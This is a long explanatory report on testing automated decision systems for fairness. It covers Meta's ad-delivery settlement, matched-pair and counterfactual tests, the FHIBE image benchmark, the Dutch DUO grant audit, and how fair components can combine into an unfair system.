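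The rule for estimating race mattered more. Meta assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability that the user belongs to it is at least 50 per cent. When Guidehouse used this threshold on the invented data, without noise, 96.0 per cent of ads had a variance of at most 10 per cent. With a threshold of 60 per cent, only 59.5 per cent did. Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice because the research literature and the financial industry use thresholds from 50 to 60 per cent. But if real ads behaved in the same way, Meta would meet a target of 81 per cent with a threshold of 50 per cent but miss it with a threshold of 60 per cent.

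Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly in the published results. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but both calculations used Meta's counts. Guidehouse had no data on individual users. Imana and colleagues point out that it also ran no ads of its own and received no information about costs. If Meta had recorded impressions wrongly, the reviewer would have had little chance of noticing.

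### Gaps in the targets

Imana and colleagues found three ways in which Meta could satisfy the targets without giving people more access to housing ads.

One way to reduce the variance is to show an ad repeatedly to the same people. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The variance is zero because each group received 100 impressions, but 100 men and only one woman have learned about the home. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

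Another gap is that coverage gives every ad equal weight. An ad with a million impressions counts the same as one with just over a thousand, so Meta could meet the targets on small ads and let the large ones fail. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues analysed about 33,000 political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The race target allows 19 per cent of ads to exceed a variance of 10 per cent. Those ads would account for 78.9 per cent of all impressions if they were the largest, compared with about 19 per cent if they were chosen at random.

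This calculation shows only what the agreement permits. Imana and colleagues did not find that Meta favoured small ads, and housing ads may differ from political ones. The reviewer could have settled the question with data it already had, by checking whether the ads that missed the limits were unusually large. Separate targets for small and large ads would prevent good results on small ads from offsetting poor results on large ones.

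The remaining gap in the settlement is that it allows levelling down, which means making groups equal by giving the better-off group less without giving the other group more. Suppose 600 women and 400 men each see an ad once, and the eligible audience is half women and half men. Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing the ad to 500 of each or to 400 of each. The second option takes the ad away from 200 women and shows it to no additional men, but it satisfies the settlement equally well. A rule against reducing total impressions would exclude that option.

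### The paired-ad experiments

To find out what the VRS did in practice, Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice on Meta's platforms, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches on the VRS, and once unlabelled. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Some of these were likely to reach a skewed audience without correction. The hair product, for example, was stereotypically associated with Black women.

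Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The researchers took their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Six ads, two attributes (race and sex) and three audiences made 36 pairs.

The VRS reduced variance by race from above 10 per cent to below 10 per cent in all 18 pairs that tested it. In 15 of those pairs, the variance fell below 5 per cent. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5 per cent without the VRS in 15 of 18 pairs.

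But the VRS also reduced average reach by 9.82 per cent across the 36 pairs and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02 per cent. These two figures largely describe the same effect, because the budgets were equal.

The researchers examined exposure by group for only one ad, which was for a hair product, and they found levelling down. In four of the ad's six pairs, both groups saw it less when the VRS was on. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell substantially and the other's did not rise to match. The researchers later corrected an error in the figures for men and said the correction did not change their conclusions.

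The reduction in variance is less certain than the reduction in reach. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery ratios of the ads that used the VRS. Measuring those ads against their own average makes a low variance more likely. However, a separate estimate, based on how many people from each group Meta had matched to accounts, put the share of Black users at 43 per cent, close to the 42 per cent estimated from the ads.

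The two copies of an ad also went to different audiences so that they would not compete with each other, and some of the differences in cost may reflect competition from different advertisers. All the campaigns were small and used voters from a single state. The experiments are good evidence that the VRS can reduce reach, but the figure of 9.82 per cent may not hold for a large property company's ads.

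Meta had by then extended the VRS to US employment and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. Imana and colleagues tested this by running the hair product ad with three target audiences. When they labelled it as housing, 43 to 44 per cent of the people who saw it were Black. With an employment or credit label, the share was 55 to 60 per cent, close to the 60 to 65 per cent without a label. The settlement's targets do not apply to employment and credit ads, and Meta may use looser limits for them.

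### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also compared the VRS with a much simpler method. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a single campaign with the VRS. In most of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group for the same money.

This makes it hard to argue that a more balanced audience must come with a loss of reach. However, equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. The researchers offered the method as a demonstration, not a finished replacement.

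It would also be difficult to use for real housing ads. Advertisers often do not know the race of the people they target, and Meta does not let them target housing ads by sex. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget for them, using its own estimates of race. But Meta would then be sorting individual users into campaigns by race, and the Justice Department's complaint had accused it of intentionally classifying users by protected characteristics. The VRS is harder to understand and apparently more expensive for advertisers, but it avoids giving the bidding software each user's race.

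### The parties' positions

The U.S. Department of Justice had concluded that the VRS would substantially reduce variances by sex and estimated race. In the department's press release on the targets, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke called them "a pivotal step" in holding Meta accountable for unlawful algorithmic bias. The department presented the agreement as a model for the industry and hoped that other companies would take notice.

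Meta never accepted that its earlier system was unlawful. Austin described the VRS as a way to distribute ads more equitably while protecting users' privacy. He wrote that approaches to fairness in digital advertising were still evolving, but that Meta could not wait for consensus before acting on housing, employment and credit ads.

Both statements date from January 2023, before any reviewer or outside researcher had published results. The later evidence supports the department's prediction about variance. It does not show that more people from disadvantaged groups saw housing ads, because neither the targets nor the reviews measured that.

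### The end of court oversight

The agreement appears to have expired on 27 June 2026, when its fixed term ended. It did not renew automatically, so the parties would have needed a new agreement or a court order to extend it. As of November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no entries on the court's docket after January 2023.

Public reporting had stopped well before then. The fifth review, which Guidehouse updated in December 2024, is the last on the U.S. Department of Justice's list. Five more four-month periods should have followed before the agreement ended. The department's page for news of the case, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, was still dated 24 January 2025 a year later. The reviews may have continued in private, since the agreement required Meta and Guidehouse to send their reports to the department but did not require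 anyone to publish them. In December 2023 Meta had promised to post future reports on its own page about the VRS, but in July 2026 that page had no later update.

It is therefore unclear whether Meta met the targets after August 2024, or whether it still uses the VRS. The Fair Housing Act still applies to its ads, but the coverage targets bound Meta only during the agreement's term. The Justice Department's promise not to sue over the same practices ended with that term, so the department could bring a new case about Meta's later conduct. A disparate impact case seems unlikely while federal policy gives such claims low priority.

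## Test data for a whole system

The developers of a component usually have a test set for it, a collection of cases with known right answers. Combining the test sets of all the components does not produce a test set for the system, because each component after the first receives only what the earlier ones pass on.

Suppose the shortlisting model in the hiring product selects 60 per cent of applicants with experience in the field and 20 per cent of those without it, in both group A and group B. Its developers test it on a random sample of all applicants, in which half of each group has experience. The model selects 40 per cent of each group, so its impact ratio is 1.00. In the real system, it receives only the applicants that the screening model lets through. If 80 per cent of those from group A have experience, but only 40 per cent of those from group B, the same model selects 52 per cent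 of group A and 36 per cent of group B, and its impact ratio falls to 0.69.

Right answers are also harder to get for a whole system than for one component. A person can check within minutes whether a CV reader recorded a degree correctly, but no one learns how rejected applicants would have done, and borrowers may default years after getting a loan. A three-month pilot can therefore compare offer rates, as the mortgage requirement does, but not error rates.

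A system's test data should start with everyone who enters the first stage and follow them to the outcome that matters, but few data sources do this well.

### What each kind of data can show

| Kind of data | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records: past cases that developers kept out of training | How the software would have treated real people | What would have happened to people the old process refused; what staff do now |
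| Public benchmarks | How one component compares with others on the same inputs | The product's own users, settings and staff |
| Data collected for the purpose from consenting people | Error rates for groups that ordinary records leave out | People who do not volunteer; real decisions |
| Matched pairs: cases that differ only in a protected attribute | Whether the attribute itself changes the decision | Disadvantage that works through other attributes |
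| Shadow runs: the system processes current cases, but nobody acts on the results | How the system handles today's applicants under its real settings | What staff do when their decision counts |
| Live pilots | Final outcomes, with real staff | Rare harms and late outcomes |
| Production logs | What happened to everyone who used the system | People who left or never applied; harm in time to prevent it |

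Shadow runs, matched pairs and held-out records can expose a fault before it affects anybody, so it makes sense to use them first. But a recruiter who knows that a shadow run has no consequences may read applications more or less carefully than usual. Only a pilot or full use shows how people ordinarily behave, and by then the errors affect real people. Amsterdam tested its welfare-screening model this way, on live applications.

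A team can fill some gaps in its outcome data by making a few decisions at random. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and a fraud office could investigate some people regardless of their risk score. Learning about a small group this way is expensive because it takes many random decisions. Suppose a group makes up 22 per cent of grant recipients and 4 per cent of its members misuse the grant. If the office checked 300 recipients at random, it would check about 66 people from the group and find two or three cases of misuse, far too few to compare with another group.

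### A matched-pair test from input to verdict

Ramadan and colleagues define individual fairness more narrowly than Dwork and colleagues did. They consider software fair to individuals if any two people whose data differ only in protected characteristics get the same decision. A matched-pair test checks this directly.

The tester first writes down the test conditions. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents CAFFE, a framework for testing language models that was inspired by an international standard for software testing. Each CAFFE test case specifies the purpose of the prompt, the context of the conversation, the fairness threshold and the test environment. An employer testing the hiring product could use a similar list. Suppose it tests with the cut-off scores intended for release and with recruiters handling their normal caseload.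 It requires the women's selection rate to be at least 0.90 times the men's across the whole 95 per cent confidence interval. This is stricter than the four-fifths rule because the two versions of an application have the same qualifications, whereas real applicants may differ in theirs.

The test then has four steps:

1. The tester takes 400 strong applications from men, with their permission, and replaces their names with invented ones. Weak applications would tell the employer little, because the system would reject both versions.
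2. The tester copies each application, gives the copy a woman's name and changes the sex on the form.
3. Both versions go through the two models and, if they get that far, to different recruiters chosen at random, so that nobody reads both.
4. The tester counts the decisions and withdraws the invented applicants before anyone makes an offer.

| | All 400 pairs | The 320 realistic pairs |
|---|---|---|
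| Both versions selected | 150 | 120 |
| Only the man's version selected | 42 | 16 |
| Only the woman's version selected | 18 | 16 |
| Neither selected | 190 | 168 |
| Women's selection rate ÷ men's | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.92 to 1.08 |

The system fails when all the pairs are included. The evidence looks strong, since a split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 would occur by luck only about three times in 1,000 if sex made no difference. But in 80 pairs the copy contained a detail that did not fit, such as a woman who had attended a boys' school, and recruiters may have taken these applications for mistakes or fakes. Only the man's version succeeded in 26 of those pairs, and only the woman's in 2. Without them the split is 16 to 16 and the system passes. The person who decides which pairs are realistic must not know the results, or they could discard pairs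 to get the outcome they want.

Even among the realistic pairs, the two versions got different decisions 32 times. Recruiters often disagree about identical applications, so it would be wrong to report every one of these differences as discrimination. The employer could measure recruiters' disagreement by sending some applications through twice unchanged.

Software can generate far more pairs than people can review. *HInter* (2025) describes a tool that changes words in a text to refer to different groups and compares a language model's responses. The tool discards any changed text whose grammatical structure no longer matches the original's, and it rejected 97.58 per cent of about 132 million texts this way. Without this check, it would have reported 8.4 million bias errors, 90.71 per cent of them from the discarded texts.

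*HInter* counts all of those as false alarms, which assumes that the check is right. Grammar is only a rough guide to realism. "She attended a boys' school" would probably pass because it has the same structure as "He attended a boys' school", while the check may reject a natural sentence because of a small change in word order. The figures are good evidence that careless substitution produces many bad pairs, but a person still needs to read a sample.

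When the output is text, the tester also needs a rule for deciding whether two answers differ. *GenFair* (2025) compares the tone of the answers and reports a fault if the two tones don't have the expected relation. A rule like this could miss the difference between two equally friendly answers that recommend different salaries.

### What to hold fixed

A system can pass every matched-pair test and still disadvantage a group. Ramadan and colleagues mention Amazon software that in 2016 excluded some US neighbourhoods with African American communities from free delivery. The software did not use customers' ethnicity, so two customers at the same address would have received the same service whatever their ethnicity, and a matched-pair test would not have detected the disadvantage.

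Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, distinguish two ways to construct the second member of a pair. The usual way changes only the protected attribute. The other also changes whatever the attribute has influenced. For example, if women in a profession earn less because of past discrimination, the second method would also give a female loan applicant's male counterpart a higher salary.

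Counterfactual situation testing uses the second approach. In an example from *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), the "male" counterpart of a female applicant also has higher values for two other attributes. The method then looks in the lender's records for women similar to her and men similar to the counterpart, and compares how the lender treated the two groups. A later paper on the method, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), adds confidence intervals. It also reports discrimination that comparing only the woman and her counterpart would miss, because both fall on the same side of the decision boundary.

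The adjustment requires a causal model, meaning a set of assumptions about how sex affects salary and everything else in the file, and experts may disagree about those assumptions. A lender may also object that a woman has to repay the loan from her actual salary, not the one she would have had as a man. The all-else-equal test is easier to defend but narrower, so a tester should report which test they used.

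### FHIBE, an image benchmark built with consent

The difficulty in testing face recognition and other image software is finding people to test it on. Developers have often taken photographs from the web without permission, then guessed the race and sex of the people in them. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) compared 27 image datasets used in fairness tests and found that their creators had withdrawn seven. Some developers respond to these problems by not checking for bias, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*.

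FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, is Sony's alternative. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants agreed to the use of their pictures in the benchmark, reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and can withdraw at any time without losing their payment. About 45 per cent of the images come from Africa.

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test models for eight tasks, including detecting faces and verifying whether two photographs show the same person. Models more often did best on people who were younger, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry, and worst on people who were older, had darker skin or had African ancestry. But individual models departed from this pattern, so a buyer cannot infer one face detector's weaknesses from another's. RetinaFace did worst on a group of people with African ancestry who use "he", while MTCNN did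 best on a group with African ancestry who use "she" and worst on a group with European ancestry who use "he".

The detailed labels also helped explain some of the gaps. The three face verification models were less accurate for women, which Xiang and colleagues traced to greater variation in women's hairstyles. A developer could then improve how the model handles different hairstyles instead of collecting more photographs of women.

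Two benchmarks can give opposite results about which group a model serves worse. Models detected people with darker skin more accurately on FHIBE, but people with lighter skin more accurately on FACET, an older dataset. Body position and how much of the body was visible accounted for much of the difference. For one model, the gap by skin tone was no longer significant in images where most of the body was visible. An acceptance test should therefore use images like those the product will receive, because a result from one benchmark may not hold for other images.

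FHIBE has other limits as a source of pass marks:

- Its pictures are less varied than those from the web, with people usually near the camera and in the centre. This probably helped models score better on it in many tasks, so a model could meet a minimum standard on FHIBE and miss it in use.
- Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each.
- Some participants may have submitted other people's photographs. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images, then searched for 400 of the remaining people and found 14 of them online. Higher pay for groups that were hard to recruit may have encouraged false claims about belonging to them.

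Collecting images with consent was also expensive. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept 10,318, or about $30 per usable image. Checks, legal work and a data platform cost about another $450,000, which raised the total to about $74 per usable image, not counting staff time.

Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) describes a dataset for evaluating fairness and robustness across people, cameras and surroundings. The dataset therefore suits tests of individual components. A police force could use it to compare face detectors, but not to evaluate the force's watchlist or how officers respond to a match.

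### When protected attributes are missing

Asking people is usually the most accurate way to learn which group they belong to, but some will not answer. If the people who expect discrimination are the most likely to leave the question blank, the test will miss many of those it is meant to protect.

Testers who cannot ask people for the attribute may infer it from a surname or an address, as Meta does. Errors in the inference can make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose an agency investigates 10 per cent of the 1,000 people in group A and 20 per cent of the 1,000 in group B, and a surname method wrongly assigns a fifth of each group to the other. The people labelled A then consist of 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and the agency investigated 120 of them. It investigated 180 of those labelled B, so people in group B appear to be investigated at 1.5 times the rate of group A,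 when the true ratio is 2.

The errors can also exaggerate the gap. Suppose half of group B live in one district, where the agency investigates 30 per cent of them, and it investigates 10 per cent of the half who live elsewhere. An address method that recognises only the people in the district gives a rate of 30 per cent for group B. It counts the other half as group A, whose rate stays at 10 per cent, so the ratio appears to be 3 rather than 2. Before relying on inferred groups, a tester should compare them with self-reported ones for a sample of people and check whether the mistakes are related to the decision.

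A third approach is to ignore protected attributes and search for any group of people whom the system treats unusually badly. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used hierarchical bias-aware clustering. The method starts with everyone in one cluster and splits it in two by characteristics such as age and education. It then repeatedly splits the cluster in which the chosen measure, such as whether the system flagged someone, varies most. It keeps a split only if both parts are large enough.

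A search like this will find differences even in random data, because it looks for them. Holstege and colleagues therefore found the clusters in 80 per cent of the data and tested the differences on the other 20 per cent. They also used the Bonferroni correction, since they compared several clusters. In simulations where every cluster had the same true average, leaving out either safeguard led to false findings of bias.

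### The Dutch student grant audit

Holstege and colleagues tried the method on a system whose bias other investigators had already found. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a risk profile to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while living with their parents. The profile was a set of fixed rules, not a learned model:

Risk score = education factor × (score for age and distance from parents + an adjustment for registration details)

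Without the adjustment, an 18-year-old on a basic vocational course who lived within a kilometre of their parents scored 1.2 × 100 = 120. A 22-year-old at university who lived more than 50 kilometres away scored 0.8 × 15 = 12. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk. Its staff then reviewed the list by hand and chose whom to investigate, often with a home visit.

The profile did not use ethnicity or migration background, so a matched pair of students who differed only in background would have received identical scores. But background was related to the facts the profile did use. In 2014, 42 per cent of students living within a kilometre of their parents had a non-European migration background, compared with 11 per cent of those living more than 50 kilometres away. The Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based its risk factors on "experience and common sense", according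 to the legal information service DataGuidance.

The audit by Holstege and colleagues covers 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. For 2014, the clustering method divided the 214,599 students with a known risk score into three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly far from parents, all at university | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
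| More often in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education and near parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The method did not use data on background. Holstege and colleagues added the last column afterwards using statistics about each combination of education, age and distance.

The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the method searched the same three characteristics that DUO's rules used, so it largely rediscovered them. Somebody still had to link the third cluster to migration background. Judging by the figures, only about 35 per cent of the students with a non-European background were in that cluster, so a remedy aimed at it would have missed most of them. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts and say that it cannot establish discrimination by itself.

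Earlier investigators had used surnames and addresses. The education ministry acknowledged that students with a "traditionally non-Dutch-sounding surname" and those in neighbourhoods with many migrants were more likely to get a home visit, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* (2024). The consulting firm PwC analysed migration figures by postcode but could not establish with certainty that DUO had treated equal cases equally.

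Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then matched DUO's records to its own data on where students and their parents were born. It released only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, so DUO did not learn any student's background. The education minister said the new data suggested that the bias was even stronger than the government had thought (*Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, Erasmus Magazine, 2024). Other agencies that cannot collect ethnicity data could use the same arrangement.

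With these data, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) followed the students of 2014 through the whole process:

| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High risk according to the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| DUO found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

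Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk label and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a visit. A test of the profile alone would have found the first gap but missed most of the second. Among students the profile had labelled high risk, staff were still 5.5 times as likely to select someone with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggested that work instructions, such as one to leave out student housing, may have contributed, but it did not investigate the cause.

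Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse. This approximates a ratio of false positive rates, but it divides by all the students in each group instead of only the innocent ones, because DUO did not know who was innocent among the 99 per cent of students it did not visit.

The outcomes of the visits seem to suggest the opposite. DUO found misuse in about 60 per cent of its visits to students with a non-European background, but in about one in six visits to everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in the first group mainly to excessive checking. That explains the group's large share of the findings, but not its higher rate of findings per visit. The group may have misused the grant more, DUO may have picked weaker cases among other students, or inspectors may have accepted weaker evidence against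 this group. Erasmus Magazine reported that DUO sometimes withdrew a grant on the basis of a few talks with neighbours, and that it lost one in four of the court cases students brought.

DUO had also visited random samples of students in 2014 and 2017. These could have shown how common misuse was in each group, but Algorithm Audit found them too small. In 2024, the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

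## Why fair components can form an unfair system

Each stage of the hiring product can pass the four-fifths rule while the product as a whole fails it. Suppose groups A and B each send 10,000 applications and an employer gets these results:

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening model | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,750 of 10,000 (47.5%) | 0.95 |
| Shortlisting model | 2,000 of 5,000 (40%) | 1,539 of 4,750 (32.4%) | 0.81 |
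| Recruiter | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 708 of 1,539 (46%) | 0.92 |
| Whole system | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 708 of 10,000 (7.1%) | 0.71 |

Group B would have had 292 more hires if the rates had been equal at every stage. Researchers call the combination of components into a system "composition", and its simplest form is a sequence of stages.

### The product rule

A group's hiring rate is the product of its rates at the three stages. For group A this is 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.10. The impact ratio of the whole system is therefore the product of the stages' ratios:

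R = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ = 0.95 × 0.81 × 0.92 = 0.71

The rule is exact, whatever caused the gaps, as long as the tester calculates each stage's rates among the people who reached it and divides the two groups' rates in the same order at every stage. The usual impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher, so it doesn't show when one stage favors one group and the next favors the other. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, the two stages had ratios of 0.68 and 0.40 by that method, and multiplying them gives a meaningless 0.27. Dividing the Black candidates' rate by the white candidates' rate at both stages gives 0.68 × 2.49 = 1.70, the correct ratio for promotions.

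The rule also gives each stage a budget. If *n* stages have equal ratios and the whole system must reach 0.8, each stage needs a ratio of at least 0.8^(1/*n*):

| Number of stages | Ratio each stage needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.98 |

An employer can divide the budget unevenly. If it allows the recruiter a ratio of 0.88, the two models need about 0.95 each.

Budgets are useful targets for the teams that build the components, but it is hard to verify that a component meets its budget. If the recruiter selects exactly half of the shortlisted candidates in each group, it takes about 155 candidates per group for the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio to lie wholly above 0.80. For a pass mark of 0.93, it takes about 1,460. Later stages also see fewer people, which makes the larger sample harder to collect. A stage can also miss its budget without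 making the system fail. For example, stages with ratios of 0.90, 1.00 and 1.00 give a total of 0.90, which is still above 0.80.

### Pipelines and qualified applicants

The product rule above covers all applicants. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) derived a version for equal opportunity, which compares only qualified people. If qualified people from a minority group pass the first stage at (1 + ε) times the majority's rate and the second at (1 + δ) times, their rate of passing both stages is (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the majority's. A positive ε or δ represents a deliberate preference to make up for known bias.

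In one example, a company has 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, interviews 20 and hires two. The same proportion of each group is qualified.

| Minority rate ÷ majority rate: interview, then hiring | Expected interviews: majority, minority | Expected hires: majority, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 3, then 1 | 15, 5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 1, then 3 | 18, 2 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 3, then ⅓ | 15, 5 | 1.8, 0.2 |
| ⅓, then 3 | 19.3, 0.7 | 1.8, 0.2 |

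The expected hires do not depend on which stage applies the preference. In the last two rows the preferences at the two stages cancel out, and both groups have a 2 per cent chance of a job. But these are averages. If each minority applicant in the last row has an independent chance of an interview, nearly half of all hiring rounds will have no minority interviewees, and a preference at the second stage cannot help applicants who did not reach it. Bower and colleagues conclude that getting the first stage right is important.

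Their rule also requires the first stage to be fair to people who are qualified for the job, which is different from being fair to people with a good CV. Suppose each group has 1,000 qualified applicants. In group A, 900 have a good CV. In group B, only 600 do, because fewer had any guidance on writing one. The screening model passes 90 per cent of the applicants with good CVs in each group and rejects everyone else. Its developers can report equal opportunity with respect to CVs, but the model passes 81 per cent of group A's qualified applicants and 54 per cent of group B's. If the later stages treat everyone they receive equally, the final ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's among qualified applicants is 0.67.

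### When the same people pass every test

Developers often test each component on all applicants, but a system can be unfair even if every component passes equal shares of each group in such a test. Suppose an applicant must pass two tests, and each test passes half of group A and half of group B, so both have an impact ratio of 1.00. In group A the same people pass both tests, perhaps because they took the same preparatory course, and 50 per cent get through. In group B the results of the two tests are independent, and only 25 per cent get through. The impact ratio for the whole system is 0.50.

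The product rule still holds. Among the people who passed the first test, the second passes everyone in group A and half of group B, so its ratio in the real sequence is 0.50. The separate checks missed this because they did not measure the second test on only the people who had passed the first. A tester can find such a problem before release by running both components on the same applicants and counting how many in each group pass both.

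More lenient tests limit this effect but do not remove it. Three tests could all pass 90 per cent of each of two groups, yet reject the same 10 per cent of one group every time and a different 10 per cent of the other each time. Then 90 per cent of the first group would pass all three tests but only 70 per cent of the second, a ratio of 0.78.

The effect reverses when one approval is enough. Suppose two lenders each approve half of each group, and a borrower needs a loan from only one of them. If the lenders approve the same people in group A but decide independently in group B, 50 per cent of group A and 75 per cent of group B get a loan, so group A now does worse, although it did better under two compulsory tests.

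Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, give a milder example of how such patterns can arise. Everyone in one group has a 75 per cent chance of approval. In the other group, half the people have a 100 per cent chance and half have a 50 per cent chance, which also averages 75 per cent. After two independent applications, the average chance of at least one approval is 93.75 per cent in the first group and 87.5 per cent in the second. A group measure would show a new gap, even though individuals' chances have moved closer together. Dwork and Ilvento treat this as a technicality of group measures, and it is a reason to look at individuals before blaming a lender.

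### Applying to several colleges

Most of *Fairness Under Composition* is about individual fairness, the requirement that the more similar two people are for the task at hand, the less their chances of an outcome may differ.

Suppose one student has a 50 per cent chance of admission at any college and another has a 1 per cent chance, and the difference in their qualifications permits a gap of at most 49 points. If both apply to two colleges, their chances of at least one place are 75 and about 2 per cent. The gap is now 73 points, although each college is fair. If the chances at each college are instead 50 and 10 per cent, and the permitted gap is 40 points, the overall gap exceeds it for two to eight applications. With more applications, the gap falls below 40 points because both students' chances approach 100 per cent. Students typically apply to five or ten colleges, so the problem arises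 at realistic numbers of applications.

A student's chance of getting a place also depends on how many colleges they apply to. If two equally qualified students have a 50 per cent chance at each college, the one who can afford a single application fee has a 50 per cent chance of a place, and the one who can afford two has a 75 per cent chance.

A university place may also be useless to a student who can't pay for it. Dwork and Ilvento describe ten equally qualified students whom a university admits. Two can pay, and the other eight need some or all of their tuition covered. The financial aid office offers everyone full aid with the same probability, which it considers fair. If that probability is 60 per cent, the two who can pay will attend with or without aid, while the other eight each have a 60 per cent chance of attending. The admissions office judged academic merit and the aid office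 treated everyone alike, but a student's chance of attending still depends on wealth.

### Ads competing for the same person

Components can also interfere with each other when they serve different purposes. Suppose a website has room for one ad, and a job advertiser competes with a seller of household goods. Two visitors are equally qualified for the job, so the job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.8. The seller bids for the first visitor with probability 0.7 and for the second with 0.2, because the first is more interested in its products. If both bid, the seller wins.

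The job ad appears only if the seller does not bid and the job advertiser does. If *p* is the seller's probability of bidding and *p*′ the job advertiser's, the chance of seeing the job ad is (1 − *p*)*p*′:

- First visitor: (1 − 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.24
- Second visitor: (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64

Each advertiser treated the two visitors fairly for its own purpose, yet the second is more than twice as likely to see the job.

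Dwork and Ilvento proved that this can happen with any two tasks and any rule for breaking ties, except for trivial tasks in which any two people are either identical or completely different. In the simplest case of the proof, two people are equal for the job but not for the household goods. The gap in their chances of seeing the job ad is *p*′ times the difference between the seller's two probabilities. The criterion requires a gap of zero, so any difference between those probabilities violates it. For other tie-breaking rules, and for people who also differ in their qualifications, Dwork and Ilvento choose fair bidding probabilities that push the gap beyond its limit. In the example above, breaking ties with a coin toss narrows the gap but still leaves chances of 0.52 and 0.72.

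The theorem shows only that some fair components can form an unfair system. If the seller were equally interested in both visitors, for example, the job ad would reach them equally. But Dwork and Ilvento expect fairness violations to be common in practice. They cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which ads intended to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because some groups' attention was in high demand.

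An advertiser that tries to correct the gap may hide it instead. Suppose there are 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women, of whom 300 are new mothers. Sellers of baby products always outbid the job advertiser for the new mothers. The job ad reaches 70 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the other women, so it reaches only 49 per cent of women overall. The advertiser then raises its bids for women until it reaches all 700 who are not new mothers. The ad now reaches 70 per cent of both men and women, but no new mothers. A tester who compares only men and women would accept this result, and an employer may not be allowed to collect the data on parenthood that would reveal the problem.

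### A fair way to choose between ads

Dwork and Ilvento also offer a remedy called RandomizeThenClassify. For each visitor, the website draws one advertiser at random, using the same odds for everyone. It then asks only that advertiser whether it wants to show its ad. If the answer is no, the space stays empty.

With even odds, each visitor in the example has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 chance of seeing the job ad. The seller's preferences no longer matter, because the website never compares the seller's bid with the job advertiser's. More generally, the draw multiplies every visitor's chance by the same number, so it cannot widen a gap between visitors. The website can run the draw without the advertisers' cooperation or any change to their models.

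The disadvantage of the draw is that people see fewer ads. In the original auction, the website filled the space 94 per cent of the time for the first visitor and 84 per cent for the second. With the draw, it fills the space 75 and 50 per cent of the time. The job ad's average chance of being shown falls only from 0.44 to 0.40, but the seller's falls by half, from 0.45 to 0.225.

A website that depends on advertising would be tempted to offer an empty space to the other advertiser. That would undo the remedy, because it amounts to breaking ties with a coin toss, and the chances of seeing the job ad would again be 0.52 and 0.72.

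### Filling a fixed number of places

A single model can produce unfair results when accepting one person leaves fewer places for others. Suppose four equally good candidates apply for one job, and an employer assesses them in order of arrival. It accepts each with a probability of 50 per cent, stops when it has filled the job, and takes the last candidate if it has rejected the others. Their chances are 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5 per cent, in order of arrival. Friends of current staff may hear about the job first, which can give them an advantage because they can apply earlier.

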